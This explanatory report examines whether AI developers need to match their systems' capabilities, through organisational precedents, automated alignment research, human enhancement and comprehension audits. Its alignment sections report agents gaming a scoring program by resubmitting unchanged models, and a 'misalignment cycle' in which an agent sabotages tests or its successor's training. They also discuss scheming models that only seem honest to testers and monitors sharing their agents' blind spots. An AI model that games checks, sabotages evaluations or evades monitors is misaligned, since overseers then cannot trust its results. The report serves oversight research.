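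The evidence on hospitals is weaker. *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) took the 100 highest-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialties and checked whether their chief executives had trained as doctors. Hospitals run by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality scale, about two thirds of a standard deviation. Doctors ran 51 of the top 100 cancer hospitals, but 235 of roughly 6,500 hospitals nationally. But all the rankings came from one year, and Goodall acknowledges that the best hospitals may be more likely to choose doctors. The quality score also depended partly on doctors' opinions of each hospital.

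A reform in Chile gives better evidence about causes. The government introduced competitive recruitment and higher pay for the chief executives of public hospitals. *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) found that the reform reduced hospital mortality by 8 per cent. People who had studied management, some of them also doctors, replaced doctors without management training. Pay and selection changed together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it suggests that knowing medicine isn't enough to run a hospital well.

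Expert directors may also favour their own profession. Pilny and Roesel (2020) found that German state health ministers who had trained as physicians expanded hospitals and their funding. Hospitals hired more doctors but treated few additional patients, and productivity grew more slowly.

Goodall's strongest evidence for a causal effect comes from basketball. Goodall, Kahn and Oswald, in *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, examined 68 head coaches in the NBA, the leading North American league, over seven seasons from 1996. Teams coached by a former all-star, one of the players picked each year as the league's best, won 5.9 to 11.4 percentage points more of their games, or about five to nine extra wins in an 82-game season.

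The researchers controlled for each team's spending on players and, in some calculations, for lasting differences between teams. Promising teams might attract all-star coaches, so the researchers also used facts that shouldn't affect results directly, such as a coach's height and home state, to predict which teams would have one. They still found a benefit from having an all-star coach, though some of these estimates were imprecise. Teams also did better in an all-star coach's first year.

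Later studies with more data found a weaker relationship between playing and coaching success. Schleu, Klasmeier and colleagues (2024), in *The Longitudinal Validity of Performance-Based Promotion in the NBA*, collected data on all 329 head coaches up to 2020 and registered their analysis in advance. They found a correlation of 0.13 between success as a player and success as a coach, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so a player's record would explain less than 2 per cent of the variation in coaching success. Zhou, He and Deng (2024), in *Why do leaders matter?*, used three decades of data and found that coaches who had been players did better in the playoffs but didn't win significantly more regular-season games.

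These studies may understate the value of playing experience, because teams probably hire a coach who never played in the NBA only if that coach has other strengths. Even so, the effect is probably smaller than Goodall, Kahn and Oswald first estimated.

None of this supports the literal requirement that developers be at least as capable as the system they build. A former all-star in his fifties would lose to any of the players he coaches, and a university president who was once a leading chemist couldn't do the history department's research. These leaders had been good at the work, or at similar work, but they weren't better at it than the people they led.

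It is also unclear how their experience helped. It may have made them better judges, but Schleu and colleagues found no sign that coaches who had been better players chose more successful line-ups, although their estimate was very imprecise. Many of the 26 university heads whom Goodall interviewed said instead that academics are more willing to follow an accomplished scholar. There is little reason to expect an AI system to do better work because its overseer has a distinguished record, so that part of the benefit may not carry over to AI.

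### The intelligent customer

Companies that run nuclear sites buy much of their engineering from contractors with more specialist knowledge. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) doesn't expect the companies, known as licensees, to match that knowledge. Under *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities*, ONR's guide for its inspectors, a licensee should instead be an "intelligent customer". This means it knows what work it needs and why, and can specify the work, supervise it and judge the result before accepting it, even if it couldn't do the work itself.

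ONR expects a licensee to have enough suitably qualified and experienced people in its own organisation to do its in-house work, define the work it needs and supervise contractors on site. These people also need enough time, so one excellent engineer supervising fifty contracts would not be enough.

Suppose a licensee orders a new cooling pump. Its staff need to know how much water the reactor requires after an emergency shutdown, how long the pump must run if the mains power fails, and which tests would reveal that the pump can't meet these requirements. They don't need to know how to design the motor or cast the housing, but if the manufacturer suggests a cheaper seal, they have to be able to work out whether the pump would still meet the requirements.

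Smaller nuclear licensees usually depend more on their suppliers, so the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects them to have a strong "intelligent customer" capability, so that they fully understand what they are buying. ONR may also examine the suppliers more closely. Similarly, an AI developer that hands more of its engineering to AI would need to pay more attention to whether its staff understand the results.

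The standard combines the oversight requirement with a demanding form of the comprehension requirement. Wentworth's client, who can't tell an expert from a pretender, would fail it. But nuclear engineers can use well-established physics to specify a pump, while nobody can yet specify a safe AI system as completely. Serious nuclear accidents are also too rare in Britain to show how much safety the standard adds.

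### Railtrack and the Hatfield crash

Railtrack, the private company that took over Britain's railway tracks in the 1990s, shows what can happen when a customer loses this capability. Its state-owned predecessor, British Rail, employed the engineers who maintained its track. Privatisation moved most of them to outside firms, which Railtrack paid to inspect and maintain the rails.

On 17 October 2000 a rail near Hatfield, north of London, shattered under an express train travelling at about 115 miles an hour. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. The independent board that investigated the crash found in its final report, published in 2006, that the rail had broken from fatigue cracks, which form as wheels repeatedly roll over the steel. The maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, had failed to manage inspection and maintenance properly. Railtrack had failed to manage the contractor's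 work and to get worn rails replaced effectively. The Railtrack manager responsible for quality standards in the area admitted to having no knowledge of railway engineering or safety.

Railtrack couldn't tell which other rails were close to breaking, so it imposed more than a thousand emergency speed restrictions, which disrupted the network for months. The company went into administration, a form of insolvency, a year after the crash. Its successor, Network Rail, had brought routine maintenance back in-house by 2004.

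Railtrack needed an accurate picture of the condition of its track and staff who could tell when a crack was dangerous, but it didn't need to be better than Balfour Beatty at repairing rails. Ignorance wasn't the only cause, though. Both companies had known for months that this rail needed replacing, and neither company replaced it in time or slowed the trains, so a better-informed company might also have acted too late.

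### Which safeguards carry over to AI

Some people find it reassuring that organisations manage specialists. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has compared future AI systems to a staff of people smarter than the person they work for. He told TIME in 2024 that intelligence doesn't create a desire to take control, and that even among humans the smartest people aren't the ones who want to dominate others.

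But directors can rely on more than their specialists' good nature. The law, for example, gives contractors a reason to be careful. In 2005 a court fined Balfour Beatty £10 million over the Hatfield rail crash, and an appeal court later reduced the fine to £7.5 million. An AI system has no money or career to lose, so the threat of a fine can influence only the companies that build or use it.

Reputation also mainly affects those companies. A contractor who cheats may lose future customers, while a developer may replace an AI model within months however well it behaves. In one respect, though, customers can learn more about an AI system than about a person. Copies of the same model share its flaws, so one failure is evidence about all of them, and developers can test the model in the same situation thousands of times before anyone relies on it.

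A client who doubts one engineer's work can ask a rival to check it, because the rival has good reason to point out mistakes. Developers can similarly ask one AI system to criticise another, although the two may miss the same mistakes.

People work at similar speeds, so inspectors can keep up with the work they check. This safeguard is rarely noticed. A crew may need several nights to replace a mile of rail that an inspector can walk along in an hour. Developers have this safeguard with AI agents only if they deliberately slow the agents down.

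Similar motives probably matter most, and developers can't assume that an AI system will have them. A contractor who cuts corners usually wants to save money or effort, so an experienced customer knows where to look. Most contractors also don't want anyone to die in a train crash. An AI system's aims depend on its training, which might produce a system without a contractor's temptations, or one with aims that its overseers would never think to look for.

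At present, developers can dismiss an AI system much as an organisation can dismiss a specialist, by switching it off or going back to an older one. But this helps only if someone else can do the work. Network Rail could take over maintenance because the contractors' staff still knew how to do it, and many of them moved to Network Rail. If AI did most of a developer's engineering for long enough, and new engineers never learned to do it, the developer would have nobody to hire to replace it.

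### Hinton's argument from precedent

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks precedent gives reason to worry. He said on BBC radio in December 2024 that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and that a baby's control over its mother was about the only one he knew.

A minister can direct a scientist who knows far more about vaccines, but the scientist may know less about budgets or getting a law through parliament, and with enough years of training each could probably learn much of the other's job. Hinton worries about systems that would be better than people at almost everything, including persuading them and predicting what they will check. No organisation has ever managed staff like that. The human record is therefore more informative about today's systems, which are better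 than their developers at some tasks and worse at others, than about the systems Hinton has in mind.

However, the lack of precedents is weaker evidence than it appears. Humans dominate less intelligent animals, but no animal designed, trained or tested humans. AI developers can do all three before they release a system, though imperfectly.

Hinton's one example, a baby and its mother, also involves no oversight. The baby can't judge whether its mother is making good decisions. It cries, and she responds because she cares about it. Hinton drew on this in August 2025 to suggest giving AI systems something like maternal instincts. If developers managed this, people might be safe with a system far more capable than they are, even if they couldn't check its work. But evolution shaped those instincts over a vast number of generations, and some mothers still neglect their children. Developers would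 also need a way to tell whether a system cared about people or had only learned to act as if it did.

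## Could developers be made more capable?

If developers can't be sure that a system cares about people, they could at least try to match its capabilities. The two main proposals are to count AI assistants as part of the team and to make the people more intelligent.

### Using each AI system to align the next

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several independent researchers have published versions of the same plan, in which people build AI systems about as good as human researchers, then have them do most of the work of aligning more capable ones. In 2023 OpenAI also set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recalls, but the team responsible later collapsed.

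In the process Bowkis and colleagues describe, people first check that an initial system, Agent 0, isn't scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims of its own. Many copies of Agent 0 then help them find ways to align a more capable system, Agent 1, and gather evidence about it. The team uses this evidence to estimate the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming. If the probability is high enough, Agent 1 joins the team and helps with Agent 2. People hand over more of the research each time, until they are like a funding body reading the results of its grants.

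Like amplification, the plan makes the team more capable as the systems improve. But here the assistants also invent the methods for training and testing the next system, besides helping a person judge its answers.

### The August 2026 experiment

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents can already do some of this work. They chose ten known failures, including deception, seeking power, making up facts and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train a small language model, and tried them. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

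The researchers measured success with three to five tests per failure. On each test, they calculated what share of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score each method closed, much as in the research on weak-to-strong generalization. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. Closing 80 per cent of the gap on one test and 20 per cent on another gives 40 per cent, and closing none of it on any one test gives zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

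Anthropic reports that the agents reduced all ten failures, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For every failure, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and, for the most part, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

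Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted their ideas without being able to test and improve them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high. The size of the lead also depends on which people the agents are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while six researchers closed 20 per cent. But the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

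Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. But in the April study of weak-to-strong training, Wen and colleagues found that agents progressed much faster when each began with a different research direction. Guidance may therefore help agents on some problems but not others.

In the August study, people had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) counts designing such measures as conceptual research, which is harder to automate than running experiments because nothing reliably shows whether it is making progress. He adds that developers might be better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment. If so, training a system to score well on their best measure could give a worse result than following their best judgement.

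One trial came closer to the full plan by using a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. But the 65 per cent may be too high, because Sonnet 5 had chosen its data using the same kind of simulated conversation used to measure the result. The two models were also almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, so the trial provides little evidence about larger differences in capability.

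### Can the team trust its assistants?

AI assistants make a team more capable only if they use their abilities for the team's purposes. Alignment research is supposed to establish whether an AI system does this, so using AI assistants to do that research seems to assume what the research has to show. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic who thinks automating alignment research is crucial, accepts that "we would need to already have achieved substantive amounts of alignment" (quoted in Transformer).

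Much therefore depends on Agent 0. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it is trustworthy. However careful the later steps are, people can't be more than 90 per cent confident in the whole chain unless they can catch Agent 0's faults without relying on it.

Developers don't have a good test for whether an AI system is ready to do alignment research. When Transformer asked alignment researchers how they decide this, they knew of no benchmark or standard checklist. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

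Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research also warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent could tamper with its successor's training data or sabotage the tests, so that each generation passes the fault on to a more capable one. They don't claim that anyone has observed a full cycle.

Defenders of the plan have three main replies. One is that the assistants can be weaker than the new system. People can still judge much of what a roughly human-level system does, so such a system should be easier to align than a superhuman one. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, makes this argument. He doesn't think researchers are ready to align systems smarter than themselves, but considers it "much easier" to build one that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it.

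Another reply is that people can check the assistants' work, so they don't have to trust the assistants completely. In the August study, a separate program scored every method, and the agents never saw the test questions. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and the researchers reported no methods from those 39. In most of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

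But the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it might share their blind spots. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention its misbehaviour in its written reasoning, but the company warns that future models may not. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a research process is only as reliable as its weakest check, and that a record of approvals doesn't show whether the reviewers could tell good work from bad.

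Checking can fail even if the assistants are honest. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next system is safe. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, together they may be little stronger as evidence than one. Assistants may also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested.

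The third reply is that the steps can be small. If Agent 1 is only slightly more capable than Agent 0, Agent 0 may be able to align it. The trial with Sonnet 5 gives this some support. But small risks add up over many steps, as they do in nested oversight, and developers may have to hold back their systems to keep the steps small.

Commercial pressure discourages both careful checking and small steps. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude spends about 80 per cent of its working sessions waiting for people, so removing that wait would make the sessions five times as fast. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (October 2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no disclosed system that set its own research agenda or designed its own successors. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, leading companies expect AI agents to develop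 their successors without any human involvement by 2027 or 2028. The developers' AI tools would then be the only developers.

### Could a system solve alignment without being dangerous?

Some critics think the plan needs a system that can't exist, one intelligent enough to solve alignment but not to defeat the people using it. Solving alignment would require a deep understanding of AI systems' aims and how training changes them. A misaligned system with that understanding would probably notice that its own aims differed from its developers', and would know how to pass those aims on to its successor.

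This is a strong objection to giving one system the whole problem and trusting its answer, but a weaker one to using AI for limited tasks. The agents in the August study reduced deception in small models without solving alignment in general, and the researchers could measure the result. Defenders also point out that the critics assume the assistants will be misaligned, when developers might be able to align a system of roughly human ability even if they couldn't align a much more capable one.

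The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people can divide alignment into parts they can check. If the hardest part is finding a new idea that nobody can test safely, thousands of competent experiments may not help. Critics also doubt that companies would use their best systems mainly for safety, since most of the companies' human researchers work on making AI more capable.

Counting AI assistants as part of the team easily satisfies the literal requirement, at least nominally, because the team can then include systems nearly as capable as the new one. It satisfies the oversight requirement only if the assistants are reliable or people can check them. It doesn't satisfy the comprehension requirement and may make it harder to meet, because people can lose skills when they leave the work to AI. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*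 reports that Christiano expects people to find large parts of AI development extremely hard even to follow.

### Making people more intelligent

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments should stop everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at almost every mental task. They suggest using the time gained to make some people intelligent enough to solve alignment.

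Enhancing human intelligence partly avoids the circularity. People with enhanced intelligence would still have human brains and human upbringings, so nobody would have to work out their motives from scratch. Those motives could still be bad, since very intelligent people also lie and seek power.

Yudkowsky and Soares want builders who understand what they are doing well enough to get it right before a mistake becomes irreversible. Their proposal doesn't aim to meet the literal requirement, since even the most intelligent person would, by definition, be less capable than a superintelligence. If enhancement worked, it would mainly help with the comprehension requirement, and with the oversight requirement where overseers lack insight, but it wouldn't give overseers time to read the work of 30,000 agents.

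There are several possible routes:

- **Embryo selection.** Parents using IVF have several embryos tested and choose the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence.
- **Repeated selection in the laboratory.** Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them, and select again. This could fit several generations into a few years, but nobody can yet do it with human cells.
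- **Gene editing.** Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, most of them very slightly, and no current method can safely change so many.
- **Changing adult brains.** Brain implants have let paralysed people control computers, but no implant or gene therapy has been shown to make healthy people much better at reasoning.

### How much could embryo selection add?

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published the best-known optimistic estimates of the IQ gain from embryo selection in 2014. They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten embryos is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a gain of 11.5 points. The best of 100 would give 18.8 points. They estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten in the laboratory would give up to 65 points.

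Real genetic scores predict much less. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting embryos with the scores then available would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Scores have improved since. In 2024 the Guardian reported that one American company was telling customers to expect more than six points, though the company has a commercial reason to be optimistic.

These are averages, and individual children vary widely around them. If siblings' IQs vary with a standard deviation of about 10.5 points, a child selected for a gain of 2.5 points would still have about a 40% chance of scoring below the average expected for the couple's children. The estimate of 65 points is far more uncertain, because it assumes that the effects of genes continue to add up well beyond the observed range, and because IQ tests can't reliably measure people at that level.

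A small rise in average IQ greatly increases the share of people with very high IQs. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If embryo selection raised the average by 10 points, about one in 100 would, so 10,000 selected children would include about 98 such people instead of 14. But if one in 50 of the extra 84 went into alignment research, the field would gain fewer than two people. Recruiting people who are already that intelligent would be much faster. The proposal therefore depends on producing people well beyond the present human range, which ordinary embryo selection almost certainly can't do.

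### A child selected in 2027

A child from an embryo selected in 2027 would probably be born in 2028. They might start research at 22, in 2050, and would then have ten years' experience in 2060.

Many forecasts for AI are much shorter. In November 2026 Christiano, in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, said he saw a high risk of AI systems taking over within three years, when the child would be a toddler. He stressed that any number for this risk is a subjective opinion. Older forecasts were longer. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined estimate gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, when the child would still be only 19.

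Yudkowsky and Soares call for a halt to AI development because they don't expect enhancement to outpace it. If enhancement depends on embryos, the halt would have to last more than 20 years. Selecting embryos over several generations in the laboratory wouldn't remove this delay, because the last generation would still have to grow up. Enhancing adults would be much quicker, but this route has the least evidence that it can work.

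### Objections to enhancement

Genetic scores for intelligence have problems that a larger study may not fix. The people in the original studies were mostly of European descent, and the scores predict less well for people of other ancestries. Some of what the scores measure comes from the homes that parents provide, not from the child's own genes. Variants linked to more education are also linked to a somewhat higher risk of bipolar disorder, so selecting for education may also raise that risk.

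In 2021 the European Society of Human Genetics called using such scores to select embryos, even to avoid disease, an "unproven, unethical practice". Selecting for intelligence also recalls the eugenics movements of the 20th century, which sterilised people by force. It could widen inequality if only rich parents can afford it, and it could suggest that less intelligent people are worth less. Defenders answer that voluntary choices by parents are very different from state coercion, and that parents already try to give their children advantages.

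That answer doesn't quite cover this proposal, which would create children in the hope that they will solve a particular problem. The children couldn't agree to this, and might prefer to do something else. Those who did go into the field might use their abilities to make AI more capable. Many of the people building today's systems are already exceptionally intelligent, yet they disagree about whether it is safe to continue.

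## What could a rule require, and could it be enforced?

Developers can't yet become much more capable without relying on AI assistants, which they would first have to trust. Governments could instead limit what developers build. The simplest law would apply the requirement literally and ban anyone from building a system more capable than its developers.

If the law required developers to match their systems at every task, it would ban harmless products such as satnavs and translation programs, just as it would have banned Deep Blue. Lawmakers could exempt narrow systems like these and apply the law only to general ones, such as the models behind chatbots. But general systems now beat their developers at some tasks and lose to them at others, so the law would have to specify which tasks count.

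If the law counted only people as developers, it would limit general systems to roughly human level. The exact limit would vary between companies. A company with a hundred outstanding scientists could legally build a more capable, and probably more dangerous, system than a company with ten ordinary ones.

If companies could count their AI tools as well, the limit would keep rising. A team that scores 60 on some test would be allowed to build a system that also scores 60. If the team then scored 70 with that system's help, it could build one that scores 70, and so on.

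### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published the best-known proposal for a ceiling on AI capability, a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) describes this as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It doesn't mention developers' ability. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports more than 50,000 signatures.

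The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* sets out two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support.

Under these conditions, a company could build a system that outperforms its staff, as long as the system was not superintelligent. It could build superintelligence too if scientists agreed that this was safe and the public wanted it. The literal requirement would forbid both, however good the evidence. But it would permit a system slightly less capable than its developers, even if they knew it was dangerous.

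It makes more sense to base permission on evidence of safety than on developers' ability, which is at best a rough sign of whether a system is safe. But the statement doesn't specify who would decide when scientists agree, or how many dissenters would be too many. The scientists would also have to be able to judge the evidence, so the oversight requirement would still apply to them.

### Testing people against machines

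A regulator would have trouble enforcing the literal requirement even if everyone accepted it. If the law applied at release, the forbidden system would already exist by then, and the company could use it internally or someone could steal it.

If the law applied before training, companies would have to rely on forecasts. Suppose a team scores 80 and expects its next system to score 70, and the errors in such forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 points. The system then has about a 16 per cent chance of scoring above 80 and breaking the law. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the team would have to aim for a system that scores about 57. Even this might not be enough, because users often find ways to improve a system's performance after its release.

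People also can't sit the same tests as a model. A model can answer 5,000 questions in an afternoon, but a developer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 21 working weeks. The company would have an interest in the result too, and could pick its best exam-takers or train the model to do badly on the test.

One company's restraint also doesn't stop another from breaking the rule. Suppose five companies could build the same forbidden system, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all five obey is about 33 per cent. A national law with penalties would make domestic companies more likely to obey but wouldn't apply to companies abroad. Every rule in this field has this problem, but it is worse for a limit on capability, because companies that obey give up the product altogether.

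### How much understanding is enough?

A comprehension requirement avoids comparing people's abilities with those of machines, since developers only have to explain what they built. It might still eventually limit how capable AI systems could be. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it, but argues that even the most intelligent person might be unable to understand some algorithms. Publishing everything about a system wouldn't help in that case. In principle, someone could rewrite any neural network as an enormous collection of "if" statements, which people could read without understanding what the network does.

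Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to define the minimum a person must understand to oversee work done with AI. They call it the Cognitive Integrity Threshold and divide it into three abilities: checking results for more than plausibility, reconstructing the reasoning behind them, and recognising when to stop.

Suppose an engineer approves AI-written code that removes duplicate documents from a model's training data. She should be able to notice that the code also deletes different documents that share an opening paragraph. If the trained model is bad at law, she should be able to trace the problem to deleted contracts without asking the AI. And if the team has tested the code only on English text, she should know not to run it on Japanese. Lin and colleagues hold that being good at one of these tasks can't make up for being bad at another.

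People can meet the threshold without being able to do the whole job by hand. A programmer can forget a language's exact syntax but has to know which assumptions the software depends on and how it can fail. Lin and colleagues would test this with the AI switched off, for example by planting a bug and asking the programmer to find the cause. They say that if people fall below the threshold, the organisation should change how the AI works with them, narrow their role, or move responsibility to someone who can bear it.

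Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight collapses suddenly. While the AI performs well, it makes up for whatever its users no longer understand, so nobody notices the loss until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but the paper offers only an argument, with no measurements of such a collapse. It also gives no figure for the minimum, and Lin and colleagues say the threshold "is not a regulatory proposal".

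A regulator would need a way to measure understanding. Writing code used to be reasonable evidence of understanding it, but *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) argues that this no longer holds when AI writes the code. Researchers have tested how well individuals understand short pieces of code, but there is no comparable test of how well a team understands a whole system.

Asking developers isn't reliable either. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 33 participants wrote some code themselves and produced some with a language model. About half rated their understanding of the two as equal. In later interviews, all 33 said they generally understand generated code less well than their own, and nine said their understanding of it is usually weak. The experiment's tasks may have been easier than their normal work, but the same person could still honestly give a regulator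 either answer, depending on the question.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose that outside experts work inside a company for months, examining its developers in person, with access to its code, documents and plans. They also propose that the company stop using work its staff can't explain.

They would examine what Bodkin and colleagues call contributions. A contribution is a piece of research or engineering that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset, a change to the training method, or an experiment and its conclusions. A single contribution may involve hundreds of code changes or hundreds of AI agents. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it, however much of it AI did.

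The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or new, or show signs of careless review. They study the work without telling the developers responsible, then call them to a meeting at short notice. The meeting lasts perhaps 90 minutes and resembles a doctoral oral examination. The developers may use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must also disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work, because the audit is meant to establish what they understood when they approved it.

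How much they need to know depends on the subject. The table uses invented questions to apply the three tiers to the engineer's team and its duplicate filter.

| Required depth | Subjects | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, research process | Which documents could the filter delete by mistake? |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Which test scores fell after the change, and how did you respond? |
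| Limited | The model's internals, root causes of its behaviour | Nothing beyond what the industry generally understands |

The people responsible can divide the knowledge among themselves, as long as at least one of them can answer questions about each important point. If the only expert on an important system leaves, the others have about two months to learn what they need before they must stop building on that person's work.

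A team passes if it shows the minimum acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examine. If it falls short only in some less important part, it gets a conditional pass and a deadline to fix this. A team fails if it has even one critical gap. It doesn't fail for poor scientific judgement alone, so a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline can pass if it knows what it left out and why.

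After a failure, the company has to pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including internal release, until the team shows that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, loses its authority to release anything, and the company must then withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. A missed meeting counts as a failure until it takes place. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no disciplinary action, since fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

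### How many audits would be enough?

Suppose the developers would fail on 10 per cent of a company's contributions. One random audit then has a 90 per cent chance of finding no failure. The chance that 22 audits all find no failure is 0.9²², or just under 10 per cent, so 22 audits have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the developers would fail on 25 per cent, 17 audits are enough for a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure, because 0.75¹⁷ is less than 1 per cent.

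These figures are more reassuring about the danger that Bodkin and colleagues have in mind, a company that is losing its understanding in general, than about rare failures. If the company makes 1,000 contributions and nobody properly understands 50 of them, all 22 audits will come back clean about a third of the time. If nobody properly understands 10 of them, it takes about 205 audits to have a 90 per cent chance of finding one. To find rare failures, the auditors would therefore depend on warning signs to decide where to look.

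The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they miss a third of those failures, 22 audits have only a 78 per cent chance of catching a company with a 10 per cent failure rate.

With 22 audits for 1,000 contributions, each contribution has about a 2 per cent chance of being audited. Bodkin and colleagues still expect the audits to change how people work. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

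### The exemption for a model's internals

Under the limited tier, developers don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does. Nobody can fully explain this, so an audit that required it would fail every company and amount to a ban on current AI systems. But without that requirement, the audit misses what worries people most. A team could pass by explaining its training data, its code and all its test results without knowing whether the model is honest or has only learned to seem honest to its testers.

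This narrows the audit considerably, but the audit is still useful. Many mistakes happen outside the model, where developers can understand what went wrong. For example, an agent might have tampered with a safety test, or a filter might have removed the examples meant to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. A team that understands its own tests is also more likely to know those tests' limits.

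More seriously, the exemption ties the standard to the level of understanding that "prevails in the industry". The standard would rise if researchers learned to read models' internals, but it would fall if every company handed its research to AI and general understanding declined. A team that knew very little about its model could then still pass. A fixed list of questions that developers must be able to answer would prevent this, although someone would have to keep it up to date.

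### Cost, rehearsal and the auditors' own competence

For a trial of 22 audits over three months, Bodkin and colleagues estimate about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, excluding the time to train the auditors and give them access. That is roughly 45 hours and 7 hours per audit, which a leading developer could easily spare. The larger burden would fall between audits, when people would have to slow down enough to understand what AI produces for them. Code review is already becoming less thorough, so this could mean giving up much of the speed that AI provides.

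Developers might also rehearse. Bodkin and colleagues reply that short notice leaves little time for it and that unplanned follow-up questions expose memorised answers. Auditors can also look for evidence, such as notes and design documents, that the team understood the work when it approved it. These measures would probably catch people who know almost nothing, but they would work less well against an intelligent engineer who spends two days having an AI explain the code. That engineer would at least understand the code by the end, but the audit would overestimate how well the company normally understands its work.

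The auditors themselves have to understand the work well enough to recognise a bad answer. Bodkin and colleagues would require them to have a subject expert's qualifications and about two weeks of introduction to the company. Auditors could use AI to prepare, but would have to run the meeting and justify the grade from their own knowledge. A review board would check whether different auditors apply the same standard.

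There are probably not enough such people. Most experts on training leading AI models work for the companies that train them, and the few outside organisations that evaluate these companies rely on their cooperation. An auditor who depends on a company for income or access has a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest remedy would be mandatory audits by auditors the company doesn't choose. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

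Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading developer. In the proposed trial, two auditors would grade each team separately and would have to agree on at least 90 per cent of the ratings. That would show whether auditors can grade consistently. But Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the trial found no gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too weak to find any.

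### What existing law requires

None of the laws and licences closest to such a rule compares developers' capability with their system's. People in some professions do have to prove their competence in an exam. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must pass a written exam and an operating test. A pilot must pass a written test, answer an examiner's questions and fly with the examiner.

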